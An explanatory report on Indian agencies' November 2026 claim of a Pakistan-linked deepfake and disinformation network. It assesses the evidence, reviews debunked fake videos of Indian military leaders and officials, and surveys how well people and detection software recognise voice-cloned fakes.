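# The Pakistan-linked deepfake network reported by Indian agencies in November 2026

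## What did Indian agencies report in November 2026?

In late November 2026, Indian security agencies claimed to have exposed a Pakistani network of more than 100 fake social media accounts (the "November network") that spread disinformation under Hindu names. The claim seems to have reached the public through a single article, *हिंदू नामों से दंगा भड़काने की साजिश* (roughly, "Plot to incite riots under Hindu names"), which the Hindi daily Amar Ujala published on 28 November.

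The figures come from a brief summary at the head of the article. The agencies identified the accounts over the 67 days from 13 September to 18 November. The accounts spread 28 major false claims, which drew more than 28 lakh (2.8 million) views, or about 100,000 per claim on average. The agencies also alleged that the network had the backing of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main intelligence agency. The Hindi phrase, *shah par*, can mean anything from encouragement to instigation, which is a looser charge than saying that ISI officers ran the accounts. The reporter, Ashutosh Bhatia, wrote that the agencies "claimed" to have exposed the network, but the headline omits that qualification.

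The claim is hard to check. The summary attributes it only to "security agencies", which could mean any of several Indian bodies. It mentions "social media" without naming a platform, and it includes no account names, list of the 28 claims or document. No ministry, police force or intelligence agency appears to have published the finding under its own name, and no second outlet, in Hindi or English, appears to have reported it. A government website may still have carried a notice that the press overlooked.

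These gaps affect what the numbers mean. It is not publicly known whether the agencies found 28 posts or 28 stories that many accounts repeated, whether the accounts were new in September or had been running for years before anyone noticed them, or how the agencies decided that the accounts were Pakistani.

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The summary mentions false claims but no videos. The word "deepfake" comes from the tags that Amar Ujala attached to the article for search engines, alongside General Seth, General Upendra Dwivedi, Ajit Doval, the Chief of Defence Staff and the "Kulgam terror attack". Tags are a fair hint about a story's subject but poor evidence of what the agencies found, since an editor can tag a story with anything that readers might search for.

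Deepfakes on these subjects did circulate in the same weeks. Anika K (2026) exposed one on 12 November in *Defence Expert Praful Bakshi Didn’t Call Kulgam Attack a ‘False Flag Operation’*, a fact-check for the Indian news site The Quint. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the 100-odd accounts posted it.

A day before this article, Amar Ujala had published another on the agencies' fear that Pakistani disinformation would grow during elections in five states, including Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous. The agencies believe that false accounts pose as supporters of political parties and post provocative material, which could set the parties' real workers against one another. On 3 December, Nanjappa (2026), in *ISI, ISPR plan massive disinformation offensive against India*, forecast a sharp increase in disinformation before the 2027 state polls. ISPR is Inter-Services Public Relations,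 the Pakistani military's media wing. Both articles describe what officials expect, so neither can confirm the November figures.

### The conflict of 2025

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and each governs part of it. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a resort town on the Indian side. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India began Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on what it described as terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

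Each country claimed to have come out ahead, and Indian officials base their explanation of the disinformation on India's version. *Inside ISI’s pan-India influencer network to spread falsehoods*, by the Indian news agency IANS, cites an official of the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, who argued that Pakistan had realised it was no match for India's armed forces. After Pahalgam, India had also declared that it would treat terrorism as an act of war. According to Nanjappa (2026), in *ISI's new war on India targets PM Modi with deepfakes and disinformation*, Indian officials believe that the ISI then gave up on direct military confrontation and turned to drug smuggling by drone, links between terrorists and organised crime, and above all disinformation.

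That last article dates from 4 July 2026, well before the November finding. The officials in it predicted that the ISI would use deepfakes extensively, with campaigns peaking during Indian army exercises, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's trips abroad and foreign dignitaries' visits to India. Their theory is reasonable and would explain why military leaders are such frequent targets, but it is a claim about Pakistani motives by unnamed officials of a rival state.

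Vicky Nanjappa, a reporter for IANS, wrote many of the 2026 articles on Pakistani disinformation, and they rely heavily on unnamed Intelligence Bureau officials. Several such articles together are closer to one office repeating its view than to a growing body of evidence.

### The protests of 2026

Two waves of protest in India provided material for false posts. The first was over a leak of the question paper for NEET-UG, the national entrance exam for undergraduate medical courses. A group calling itself the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led the protests, which included a march on 20 July at Jantar Mantar, the usual protest site in central Delhi.

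Police and intelligence officials soon reported Pakistani interference. On 23 July the Delhi police claimed to have identified more than 480 Pakistan-based accounts spreading misinformation about the protest. The same accounts had been active during Operation Sindoor, according to Senjo M R (2026), in *Delhi police flag over 480 Pak handles spreading fake posts*. Two days later, Deputy Commissioner Rohit Rajbir Singh said police had identified and blocked more than 400 accounts. Webindia123's *Over 400 Pak-operated social media handles identified spreading fake content* (2026) reports that he described deepfake videos, other AI-generated material and edited photographs. Intelligence officials were particularly worried about the army. Prokerala's *Intelligence agencies warn of deepfake campaign targeting Army amid CJP protests* describes videos in which people in uniform appeared to make political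 remarks, which the agencies suspected were misleading or fabricated.

The unrest eased after the government took action against Dharmendra Pradhan, who had been education minister. By 1 August, the agencies were seeing a sudden rise in deepfakes about Prime Minister Modi, according to *Pakistani deepfake campaign shifts focus to PM Modi to reignite student protests* (Nanjappa, 2026). Scores of videos claimed that he wanted strict action against students who had protested, although the government had promised not to take coercive measures or legal action against peaceful protesters.

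The second wave falls within the period covered by the November finding. In October people were protesting against the Special Intensive Revision (SIR), in which India's Election Commission rechecks the voter rolls. Critics fear that eligible voters will be removed. *ISI's digital jihad* (Nanjappa, 2026) cites an Intelligence Bureau official who linked these protests to more than 5,000 new accounts created in Pakistan within two weeks. Many of the posts falsely reported police shootings, baton charges and tear gas, which the official took to be an attempt to provoke young people into real violence. However, the same article reports that investigators thought both Indian and Pakistani accounts were involved.

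The article about the 5,000 accounts appeared on 14 October. Webindia123's *Handle registered in Pakistan* (2026), published the same day, reported that the Delhi police's cyber unit had traced "at least one" suspicious account to Pakistan while investigating rumours spread during recent protests in the capital.

These counts cannot all measure the same thing. They were more than 480 accounts in July, 5,000 in two weeks of October, and just over 100 for the whole period from mid-September to mid-November. Perhaps the November count covers only accounts that the agencies had examined closely, while the October count covers every new account that looked suspicious. If so, the November count would be more credible than the October one. This is a guess, because no agency has published its criteria for any of the three counts.

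### The people and offices involved

General Dhiraj Seth was army chief at the time of the November finding. His predecessor, General Upendra Dwivedi, still held the post in March 2026, so older fakes of "the army chief" show a different man. On 14 October, according to IANS's *Part of Pakistan's disinformation campaign* (2026), the Army publicly denied a rumour that Modi was preparing to remove Seth. It blamed "Pakistan-linked propaganda accounts" and tagged two X accounts whose handles contained the common Indian surnames Tiwari and Sharma. The date, target and surnames match the description of the November network, but there is no public list of the network's accounts to check whether these two belonged to it.

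The Chief of Defence Staff is India's most senior military officer and coordinates the army, navy and air force. General Anil Chauhan took the post in 2022, and the government later extended his term to the end of May 2026. The tag on the Amar Ujala article gives only the office, so it is unclear from the tag who the target was. The National Security Adviser is the prime minister's chief adviser on security and intelligence. Modi appointed Ajit Doval to the post in 2014, and Doval's name appears in the tags.

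Kulgam, the other lead in the tags, is a district in Indian-administered Kashmir where militants attacked twice in 2026, on 1 August and 11 November. *Lashkar's proxies fail to mask its role in back-to-back Kulgam terror attacks* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that Indian investigators attribute both attacks to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. The tag most likely refers to the November attack, which came a week before the agencies' count ended. Pakistan rejects the accusation. On 12 November its state broadcaster published *Indian media resorting to old tactic over Kulgam attack* (Radio Pakistan, 2026), in which unnamed sources accused India of staging false-flag operations, meaning attacks on itself that it then blames on Pakistan. That article appeared more than two weeks before the Amar Ujala article and was a reply to the accusations over Kulgam, not to the claim about the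 accounts.

PIB Fact Check, the fact-checking unit of the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, does much of the public debunking. IANS's *PIB Fact Check flags AI-generated deepfake video of Army Chief* reports that the unit warned of a deepfake of Dwivedi on 9 March 2026. A week later it warned of a fake of a former army chief, Manoj Pande, according to NewKerala's *India Warns of Pakistani Deepfake Video Targeting Former Army Chief* (2026). It pointed to the original video, in which Pande was talking about future security preparedness. Readers can check this kind of correction without trusting the government, because anyone can compare the fake with the original. But the unit also regularly blames "Pakistani propaganda accounts", and for that claim readers have to take the word of one party to the conflict.

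### Some terms

The deepfakes are often simple. Someone takes genuine footage of a general giving a speech and replaces the sound with a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, found a group of X accounts using this technique to target India's military chiefs. Pamposh Raina of India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit told BOOM that some of the cloned speech contained Urdu words. Raina's team came to expect a manipulated version whenever one of the chiefs made a public statement.

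A false persona is an account whose name, picture and biography belong to an invented person, in this case usually an Indian with a Hindu name. An Indian reader may dismiss a post attacking the army if it comes from an account in Pakistan, but the same post from an apparent fellow citizen sounds like domestic dissent. BOOM's *AI-Powered Disinformation Campaign Targets India After Pahalgam Attack* describes many profiles that posed as Indian until metadata placed them in Pakistan.

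An influence operation is a coordinated, covert effort to shape what a public believes or does. It can spread lies, but it can also push true stories or opinions through false personas. The term applies to operations on any side. For example, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, used it to describe more than 1,400 apparently fake accounts that promoted the Indian army and government.

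Attribution means establishing who runs or directs such an operation, which is a separate task from showing that a video is fake. A fact-checker can prove that a general never said certain words without knowing who made the video. Evidence that an account is in Pakistan helps with attribution, but it does not show that the account's operator works for the ISI.

### Sequence of events

- **7 May 2025:** India begins Operation Sindoor, 15 days after the Pahalgam attack.
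- **27 November 2025:** OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Indian Army Chief, Spreads Misinformation* (2025) records fakes of General Dwivedi.
- **9 March 2026:** PIB Fact Check warns of another deepfake of Dwivedi.
- **4 July 2026:** Unnamed Intelligence Bureau officials predict a large ISI deepfake campaign.
- **20 July 2026:** Protesters march at Jantar Mantar over the exam leak.
- **25 July 2026:** Delhi police announce that they have blocked more than 400 accounts.
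- **1 August 2026:** Militants carry out the first of the year's two Kulgam attacks.
- **13 September 2026:** The period of the November finding begins.
- **14 October 2026:** The Army denies that Modi is about to remove General Seth.
- **11 November 2026:** Militants attack in Kulgam again.
- **18 November 2026:** The period of the finding ends.
- **28 November 2026:** Amar Ujala publishes the agencies' claim.

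## What did the false videos and posts say, and how were they disproved?

Without the agencies' list of 28 claims, outsiders cannot tell which posts the agencies counted. But The Quint and the Indian Army, which runs its own fact-checking account on X, both debunked many fakes in the same weeks. The table lists seven claims about the armed forces or Kashmir that one or both of them debunked between 13 September and 18 November 2026. The dates are those of the debunking, so the posts are a little older.

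| Debunked | Target | False claim | Form | Link to the November network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | Lt Gen Balbir Singh, a corps commander | The Army has removed him | Forged order | Date and theme; the Army named some accounts as Pakistan-linked |
| 6 October | General Dhiraj Seth, army chief | He told soldiers to drink cow urine | Real video, AI-altered sound | Date and target; the Army blamed an account from an older Pakistan-linked network |
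| 14 October | General Seth | Modi is about to remove him | Plain text | Date and target; the Army named two accounts with Hindu surnames |
| 26 October | Indian soldiers in Arunachal Pradesh | Chinese troops searched them | Old video, false caption | Date and theme; the Army blamed Pakistan-linked accounts |
| 5 November | Lt Gen Manoj Kumar Katiyar, retired | China has advanced 25 km into India | Real video, AI-altered | Date and theme only |
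| 12 November | Rajnath Singh, defence minister | Army morale is very low | Real video, AI speech | Date and theme only |
| 12 November | Praful Bakshi, defence analyst | The Kulgam attack was a false flag | Real video, AI speech | Date and theme, plus a match with one of Amar Ujala's tags |

The last column is weak throughout. Nobody has shown that any of the seven came from the November network.

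### Real footage with new words

Four of the seven fakes put new words over genuine footage, so the best way to disprove them is to find the original.

The Kulgam video was faked and debunked within 27 hours of the shooting it discussed. At about 2:15 pm on 11 November, gunmen on a motorcycle fired at a checkpoint and injured three members of the Central Reserve Police Force, a national paramilitary force. The Indian news agency ANI posted Praful Bakshi's reaction the same day. In an altered version that soon circulated, Bakshi appeared to say that the timing was suspicious because the opposition Congress party was demanding the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, and that the attack was a false flag to distract the public. Anika K searched for earlier copies of the same images, found ANI's clip, and published a correction. In the genuine clip, Bakshi calls the attack very sad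 and says that Indian intelligence had "slipped up". The fake replaced this believable criticism, which was already awkward for the government, with a conspiracy theory.

The fake video of Rajnath Singh was based on a speech he gave to soldiers during a Diwali visit to a war memorial in Sikkim. ANI posted footage of the speech on 8 November. In the fake version, Singh tells the soldiers, "I know that your morale is very low", and promises that India will one day be *Vishwaguru* again. The word, which means "teacher to the world", is popular with Modi's supporters and makes the speech sound more authentic. Anika K (2026), in *Video of Rajnath Singh Talking About 'Low Morale' in Indian Army*, found both ANI's clip and a longer recording on Singh's own YouTube channel. The longer recording is better evidence because a news agency's clip is usually an excerpt, and someone could argue that the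 damaging remark came just before or after it.

General Katiyar led the Army's Western Command until he retired this spring. The fake video shows him warning that China has advanced about 25 km into Indian territory and that India has been unable to stop it. He appears to be talking about Arunachal Pradesh, a north-eastern state that China claims as its own. People shared the video as a clip from February, as if he had foreseen the danger. *No, Former Lt Gen Manoj Kumar Didn't Issue Warning About Arunachal Pradesh* (Anika K, 2026) shows that the images come from an interview that ANI posted on 30 March, the eve of his retirement, and did not exist in February. In the real interview, he looked back on his career and talked about Operation Sindoor and flood relief.

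In one of the four fakes, General Seth appears to tell the story of a Major Rajendra Pratap, who drank cow urine for 40 days to quench his thirst during the 1965 war with Pakistan, and to recommend the practice to today's soldiers. Some Hindus regard cow urine as medicinal, and jokes about it are often used to mock Hindu nationalists. In *Clip of COAS Dhiraj Seth Stating That Major Pratap Drank Urine*, Anika K (2026) used a "Republic Pulse" logo left on the video to find the original from the news outlet Republic. In the original, Seth chats with veterans at an eye-surgery camp in Kashmir and tells no such story. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, had posted the same footage on 25 September.

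The Quint also ran detection software on these videos. One program rated both the Singh and Bakshi clips as more than 99% likely to contain AI-generated speech, and seven detectors flagged the Seth clip. These results are useful support, but weaker evidence than the original videos.

### A forged order, a rumour and an old video

The other three claims needed different methods, and for two of them the public evidence is thinner.

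The forged order required Lieutenant General Balbir Singh, who commands the 15th Corps in Kashmir, to report to headquarters at once. It appeared after Indian forces killed a Lashkar-e-Taiba member in the Budgam area on 29 September. According to *Fake Document Claiming Army Commanders Removal Debunked* (Chouhan, 2026), the Army believed the forgers wanted it to look as if a Pakistani military official's press conference had led to Singh's removal. The Army said that no such order existed, that the document was AI-generated, and that its language and format were wrong. The article does not list the errors, so readers can't check them. The Army also said that several accounts posted identical material between 9:22 pm and 11:22 pm, which suggests coordination but doesn't show whether the order was genuine.

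The rumour about General Seth was harder still to disprove, because there was no video and so no original to find. According to the rumour, Modi wanted to remove Seth for speaking against the Chief Election Commissioner, and officers had instructions to disobey Seth's orders. The Army's fact-checkers called the claim "fabricated" and posted with "malicious intent", but IANS reports no evidence beyond their word. The best evidence against the rumour is that Seth was still army chief at the end of November, though this doesn't prove that Modi never considered removing him.

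The old video was easier to disprove. Accounts that the Army linked to Pakistan claimed it showed Chinese troops searching Indian soldiers in Arunachal Pradesh. On 26 October, the Hindi news site Jagran reported the Army's explanation that the video showed a 2016 anti-terrorism drill in Bengaluru (*इसे सैन्य टकराव न समझें*, roughly "Don't mistake this for a military clash", 2026).

### How close do these cases come to the November network?

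The rumour about Seth's removal is the closest match, because the two handles that the Army tagged contain Hindu surnames. But the Army only said that these accounts were circulating the claim. It did not say who started the rumour, or how it knew that the accounts were linked to Pakistan.

The cow urine video has the best-documented link to an older network. The Army blamed it on @InsiderWB, an account in the mostly Pakistani network that BOOM described after Operation Sindoor. India had already asked X to withhold that account. The agencies may well have counted it again in the autumn of 2026, but @InsiderWB is not a Hindu name, and neither are ReturnBabais and ShadowFox11, two of the accounts the Army named over the forged order.

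Amar Ujala's tags contain a few more hints. "Kulgam terror attack" fits the Bakshi video. "General Upendra Dwivedi" is harder to explain, because Dwivedi handed over to Seth on 30 June. Either someone was still making fakes of a retired army chief in the autumn, as with Katiyar, or the article also covered older cases. Another tag names Ajit Doval. *Ajit Doval Didn’t Express Disappointment With US at Colombo Security Conclave* (Anika K, 2026), published by The Quint, debunks a deepfake in which he complains that the United States has not taken Indians to the space station despite India's sacrifices. But it appeared on 1 December, 13 days after the count ended and three days after Amar Ujala's article, so the tag must refer to something else unless the clip had been around for some time.

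Another fake that falls just outside the agencies' count shows Rajnath Singh saying that without its French-made Rafale jets, India would have lost an entire squadron to Pakistan during Operation Sindoor. *Viral Video of Rajnath Singh Commenting on BJP’s ‘Rafale Scam’* (Anika K, 2026) debunked it on 27 November, nine days after the count ended. The video closely resembles the earlier fake of Singh, so if there was a campaign, it probably continued after the count ended.

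Resemblance is poor evidence of who made a video, though, because people with different loyalties can use the same technique. On 16 September, *AI-Altered Videos of Pakistan’s Defence Minister Being Shared as Real* (Anika K, 2026) debunked two altered clips of the minister, Khawaja Asif. Presumably a Pakistani network trying to embarrass India did not make them.

These cases also don't match Amar Ujala's headline, which was about a plot to incite riots. The article's tags include "communal disinformation", and in India "communal" usually refers to conflict between religious groups. But the seven claims are attacks on the Army and the government, and none sets Hindus against Muslims. Perhaps the riot-inciting posts were among the 28 claims and fact-checkers missed them, or perhaps they were in Hindi and reached a different audience. If neither is true, the headline overstated what the agencies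 had found.

### The same themes in earlier fakes

Division within the armed forces is the most common theme. Three of the seven autumn claims fit it: that a corps commander had been sacked, that the army chief was about to go, and that the defence minister had admitted to low morale. A more extreme version had come out of the July protests over the exam leak. It showed General N.S. Raja Subramani, by then Chief of Defence Staff, announcing that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned because police had beaten their children with sticks at Jantar Mantar. He asked Modi to get the education minister to resign and added, "Otherwise, our armed forces will be divided." IANS's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026) reports that PIB Fact Check published the original, which was an invitation to a football tournament.

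That video was one of at least 20 deepfakes about the protests posted by a network of Pakistan-linked accounts, according to *How Pro-Pak X Handles Used AI-Driven Deepfakes To Exploit CJP Protests* (Alphonso, 2026), a study for BOOM. Besides Subramani, the deepfakes imitated the head of the air force, two lieutenant generals and senior Delhi police officers. Alphonso identified the network as the one BOOM had reported on in December 2025 and named two of its accounts, @InsiderWB and @Hawkss_eye, which makes the study easier to check than the agencies' November claim. There could have been many more deepfakes that BOOM did not find.

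Several fakes stir up religious hostility by presenting the Army as a tool of Hindu nationalism. In October 2025, accounts circulated a speech by Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Army's head of military operations, altered so that he seemed to warn that "saffronization" would damage morale. Saffron is the colour of Hindu nationalism. Ghai gave the real speech on 18 October at a conference held by Republic's media group. Republic World's *PIB Exposes Pro-Pakistan Social Media Handle's Deepfake Propaganda Targeting Indian Army DGMO* (2025) reports that PIB Fact Check posted a link to the unedited recording. In another clip, General Dwivedi appeared to announce that the Army would halve the number of non-Hindu soldiers by 2028. BOOM lists it among more than 30 AI-altered videos that fact-checkers had flagged since the Pahalgam attack. Pamposh Raina also noticed distorted insignia and altered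 name tags in some of these videos, so their makers sometimes changed the picture as well as the sound.

*Weaponizing Narratives* (2026), by the Indian fact-checking organisation DFRAC, covers posts from February to May 2026 that it attributes to Pakistan-linked accounts or to accounts that amplified them. One post claimed a religious motive for a triple murder in Keonjhar, in eastern India, which resulted from a family dispute. Another claimed a religious motive for the killing of a young man over money. These claims could do more harm than a fake speech, because anyone who looks up the deaths will find that they happened.

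A third theme is that India is hiding its losses, either to Pakistan or to China. Katiyar's 25 km and the supposed search of Indian soldiers are both examples. According to DFRAC, an AI-manipulated video in the spring showed General Ghai admitting to battlefield losses in Operation Sindoor. People also shared a genuine podcast clip of an Army veteran as an admission that a Pakistani missile had hit the Pathankot air base. In November 2025 a deepfake showed General Dwivedi proposing to give Arunachal Pradesh to China so that Beijing would stop supporting Pakistan. According to press reports collected by the OECD, PIB Fact Check denied it, and BOOM found that someone had laid a fake voice over the video. That same month an Indian-built Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show, and a fake soon appeared in which the air force chief, Air Chief Marshal A.P. Singh, criticised the government over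 it. Because the crash was real, viewers had a reason to expect a statement like this.

A November 2025 fake also showed General Dwivedi saying that Sonam Wangchuk had died in custody. The government was holding Wangchuk, a climate activist from Ladakh, in a Jodhpur jail. PIB Fact Check called the video AI-generated, and Wangchuk's wife denied the rumour of his death. Her denial is more convincing than the government's would have been on its own, because she would have had every reason to speak out if he had died in jail.

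The last theme is contempt for protesters. In July, many of the fakes showed politicians from Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) mocking students or threatening them with arrest and job blacklists. Alphonso names Modi and seven other BJP politicians among the targets. Another fake showed Dharmendra Pradhan refusing to resign as education minister, but he resigned on 25 July. The fakes about Modi and the students that Nanjappa reported in August also fit this theme. None of the seven autumn claims shows an official insulting protesters, although two of them, the false-flag claim involving Bakshi and the rumour about Seth's removal, draw on the voter-roll dispute.

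### Claims that contradict one another

The fakes were inconsistent with one another. In July, they showed one Delhi police officer defending the crackdown on the protesters and another resigning because his superiors had forced him to frame them. Some of the fake officers accused the students of working with outside forces, while others criticised the government's treatment of them. The fakes showed General Ghai worrying about Hindu nationalism in the Army a month before they showed General Dwivedi seeming to enforce it. In October 2026, they portrayed General Seth as a crank who recommended cow urine and, about a week later, as a man of principle whom Modi wanted to sack.

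One of the July fakes imitated a broadcast by the Indian news channel NDTV and claimed that Abhijeet Dipke, the founder of the Cockroach Janta Party, had taken money from the Pakistani politician Bilawal Bhutto Zardari. It is odd for accounts linked to Pakistan to accuse Pakistan of funding the protests, but Alphonso reads the network's contradictions as a way of exploiting political divisions. On this view, the network can anger both sides without anyone believing the whole story, because government supporters take the fakes as proof that the protesters are traitors, while protesters take them as proof that the government despises them.

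That is plausible, but the operators may instead post whatever is likely to attract attention that day, or BOOM may have grouped together accounts that different people run for different reasons. The content of the videos is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

People who saw the fake NDTV broadcast had no clear official answer to compare it with. On 24 July, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the alleged foreign funding, and it replied that it had "no information to share". When an X user posted that this confirmed there was no foreign money, the ministry's fact-checkers called the post misleading.

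### How many of the claims needed AI?

Four of the seven autumn claims depended on AI, while the rumour about Seth and the old drill video did not. The forged order is a borderline case because the Army says that AI produced it, but such an order can be forged without AI. IANS's *PIB Fact Check debunks fake 'Operation Sindoor 2.0' letter* (2026) reported that PIB Fact Check had dismissed a similar forgery in June 2026, a letter in which the Defence Secretary supposedly set out plans for an "Operation Sindoor 2.0". Later that month, just before Seth became army chief, a viral post claimed in one sentence that he was the uncle of a man whom police had arrested for impersonating a brigadier. The Week's *Fake news alert* (2026) reported that the two were not related.

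Broader samples contain even less AI-generated material. For the week of 9 to 13 November, The Quint's *WebQoof Recap* (2026) picked out five of the most viral false claims it had debunked. Only the Singh and Bakshi videos were deepfakes. The other three were genuine videos with false captions. For example, people shared footage of the United Arab Emirates' National Day in 2023 as Muslims celebrating Diwali in Dubai, and some added that Muslims in India "have a problem with it". This was the week's clearest example of religious hostility, and it targeted Indian Muslims. The recap does not link it to Pakistan.

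DFRAC's study of February to May lists 13 fact-checks. It labels two of the videos as AI-manipulated, and two others may also be AI-manipulated: a "doctored" clip of Modi declaring war on Pakistan and Iran, and a clip of an air marshal criticising the Rafale deal. Most of the rest are old footage, misleading captions or false claims about real events. BOOM's figures of 20 and 30 count only deepfakes, so they don't show what share of all the false posts used AI.

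None of these samples is random, since fact-checkers choose popular claims that they have some hope of disproving. Still, the use of AI follows a fairly clear pattern. A new caption on an old video is enough to lie about an event, but AI is by far the easiest way to show a particular general saying something he never said. Deepfakes are therefore probably more common among false claims about military leaders than among false claims about India in general.

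The rumour that Modi would remove Seth may have been harder to deal with than the deepfakes, because it had no original to find and the Army could only deny it. Fact-checkers could find an original for each of the four deepfakes from the autumn, often because the makers had used footage from a major news agency.

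## How are such videos made, and how reliably can software detect them?

Each of the four autumn deepfakes began as a genuine recording, which is probably the easiest way to fake a real person convincingly. The maker gives a voice-cloning model a sample of the target's speech. The model turns the sample into a set of numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent, and then generates speech in that voice from a new script. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) that a few seconds of audio are now enough. Alternatively, someone can record the script and have a model convert the recording into the target's voice, which preserves the speaker's timing and emphasis.

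A second model then redraws the mouth and jaw, frame by frame, to match the new words, a step called lip-syncing. The uniform, podium and audience can stay as the camera recorded them.

Senior officers are easy targets because they give long speeches into good microphones, often facing a fixed camera, and news agencies post the footage. In BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*, Pamposh Raina of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit explains that military leaders appeared in the media more after Operation Sindoor, which made manipulating their videos easier. Most Indians also know Modi's voice far better than any lieutenant general's, so a clone of a general's voice probably doesn't need to be very good.

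A maker can skip lip-syncing and change only the sound, or only part of it. CyberPeace's *AI-Generated Audio Falsely Claims COAS Admitted to Loss of 6 Jets* describes a video of General Dwivedi's genuine address at IIT Madras, an engineering university, with AI-generated audio added partway through. This takes much less computing than generating a whole scene. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made five-second clips of invented public speakers with freely available models, and each clip took between 3 and 33 minutes on a single high-end processor. They did not use commercial video services to make clips of official statements, because the platform's rules restricted such content. Someone who starts from real footage also avoids those restrictions.

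The cloned voices are also good enough to fool most listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025). Shirin Anlen, who ran a project on suspicious election clips for the human rights organisation WITNESS, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that audio fakes seemed the easiest to make and the hardest to detect.

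### Signs that people can see and hear

Some fakes have flaws that people can see or hear. In July 2026 BOOM noticed unnatural jaw movements and mismatched lip movements in fakes of Generals Dwivedi and Seth. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn checked a fake of an Indian officer that Pakistani users were sharing, and found distortion around his head and an abrupt change in the background tone when he began to criticise the BJP. One would expect such a change from a splice, since cloned speech doesn't automatically have the echo and hum of the original room. The distorted insignia and name tags that Raina noticed are also signs of a fake.

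Raina's observation about Urdu words is harder to use. Hindi and Urdu share their grammar and much of their everyday vocabulary, so an Indian officer may well use words of Urdu origin. A formal Urdu word where an Indian officer would normally use a Hindi or English one is a better clue, but it is stronger evidence of who wrote the script than of whether the voice is machine-generated.

The other signs are not conclusive either. Heavy compression blurs name tags in genuine videos, and legitimate dubbing leaves lip movements that don't match the speech. The bigger problem is that good fakes may have no visible signs.

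Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested how well people can tell fake speech from real by ear. In their online listening game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about English clips, about half of them fake. The fakes came from 138 speech generators. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. They recognised fakes from commercial voice services least often, at 61.3%.

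These people had chosen to play a game about spotting fakes, and the game showed them the right answer after every clip. Someone scrolling through X would probably miss more fakes, though they might also be less suspicious of genuine clips.

How well people recognise fake videos varies with the material. Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who recognised 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fully generated ones. The volunteers also saw some lip-synced fakes, which are closer to the Indian cases, and recognised 83% of those made with one tool and 45% of those made with another. Because the clips had no sound, the volunteers couldn't compare the lips with the words, so this test may understate how well viewers can spot such fakes.

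Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a video is real. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly judged 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos, and felt equally sure about both.

### What a detector's score means

Detection software is usually a classifier trained on many clips labelled "real" or "fake" until it can separate the two. It responds to statistical patterns in the sound or picture and has no information about whether the general said the words. Those patterns may be traces of synthesis or something else that happened to distinguish the fakes in the training data. If all the genuine clips came from noisy halls and all the fakes were clean, a classifier could do very well in training by treating clean sound as fake. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that such shortcuts account for much of the field's apparent progress.

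Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for the detection company Neural Defend, tested the company's audio detector on recordings in which an AI editor had changed a single word. The detector flagged only 31% to 37% of them, but it flagged 100% when the whole file had also passed through the editor's compression step. It was responding to traces of compression throughout the file rather than to the changed word.

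A detector outputs a score, typically from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News reported a score of 99.4% for the fake in which General Ghai warns about "saffronization". That score means a 99.4% chance that the clip is fake only if someone has calibrated the detector on similar material, that is, checked that about 99 out of 100 clips with such a score really are fake. A low score can be just as misleading. Among the social media fakes that Neural Defend's detector missed, the median score was 0.007, so it rated at least half of them as almost certainly genuine.

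Someone has to choose the threshold score, often 0.5, above which a clip counts as fake. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. The choice can matter more than the quality of the detector. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool from Hive on 173 political videos. The tool had a 78% chance of scoring a random fake higher than a random genuine clip (a measure called AUC, on which guessing gets 50%). Yet at the usual threshold it classified only 45% of the videos correctly. Fewer than a fifth of the videos were genuine, so most of its mistakes must have been missed fakes.

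A better threshold would have helped, but finding one requires a set of similar clips already known to be real or fake, which few users have.

### Tests on fakes from real circulation

Detectors perform much worse on real-world material than in laboratory tests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, in 52 languages, that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024 on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used largely by journalists. On this material, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by about half compared with the tests their developers had used. One well-known audio detector fell from nearly perfect to 43%, which is worse than guessing. The best commercial tools classified 78% of videos and 89% of audio clips correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the analysts had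 used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips.

Lin and colleagues tested three commercial video detection tools on videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025, mostly in the United States. The tools were right 45%, 75% and 77% of the time, while calling every video fake would have been right about 82% of the time. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI has since replaced, was better than all three at ranking fake videos above real ones, with an AUC of 85%, but it classified only 69% of the videos correctly.

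The most relevant test for India is of speech, because the fakers always change the sound. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on 24,529 short real and fake clips of 180 public figures speaking, in 14 languages, gathered from X, YouTube, Facebook and four other platforms. The equal error rates were between 40% and 50%. An equal error rate of 40% means that, at the threshold where the two error rates match, the detector misses 40% of the fakes and flags 40% of the genuine clips as fake. One detector had an equal error rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory test and 49.4% on these clips.

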